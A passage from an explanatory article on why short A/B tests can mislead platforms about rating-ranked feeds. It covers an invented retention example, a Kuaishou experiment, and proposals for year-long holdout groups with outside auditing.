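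| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | Constructive or surprising posts, or reliable news | 12–19 weeks | Minutes up slightly on X, down slightly on Facebook and Reddit | Experience slightly worse |
| Meta's notifications | Notifications people would rate highly | 1 year | Visits fell, then passed their old level | Satisfaction rose |

An invented example shows how little two weeks can reveal. Suppose a feed ranked by ratings immediately cuts each person's visits by 1%. It may also reduce the share of users who leave each month from 2% to 1.8%, or it may have no effect on how many leave. The change in total visits would be:

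| | After 2 weeks | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people leave | −0.9% | +0.2% | +1.5% |
| As many people leave as before | −1.0% | −1.0% | −1.0% |

After two weeks, the two cases differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. A platform that judged the feed by sessions would probably reject it in both, although in one of them the platform would be gaining visits within five months.

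Differences that small are also hard to measure. *SWIM* (2026) describes a seven-day test of a new way for Kuaishou to choose from about 70 possible lists of videos. The test covered 5% of traffic on an app with more than 400 million daily users, so roughly 20 million people. Seven-day retention rose by 0.048%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.09%. With 200,000 people, the interval would have been about ten times as wide. EASQ's retention gains, just over 0.04%, were about as large as the gain from this engineering change.

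Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) write in *Better Feeds* that platforms rely on short tests anyway because investors want growth every quarter and because it is risky to continue an experiment whose first results look bad. The Knight-Georgetown Institute adds that employees' bonuses and promotions can depend on engagement, and that most platforms keep no control group for longer than a quarter.

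Moehring and colleagues want platforms to freeze the feed design for a group of users for at least 12 months and to start a new group every year. Platforms would publish survey results and the share of each group still active daily after 1, 6 and 12 months. An outside auditor would check that the company maintained the old feed properly, since a neglected one would make the new feed look better than it is.

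This comparison would combine all of a year's changes, so it couldn't show what the ratings had contributed. To measure that, a platform would have to remove only the ratings from one group's ranking. It would also have to continue the test through any early loss of visits for long enough to learn whether the loss was permanent.
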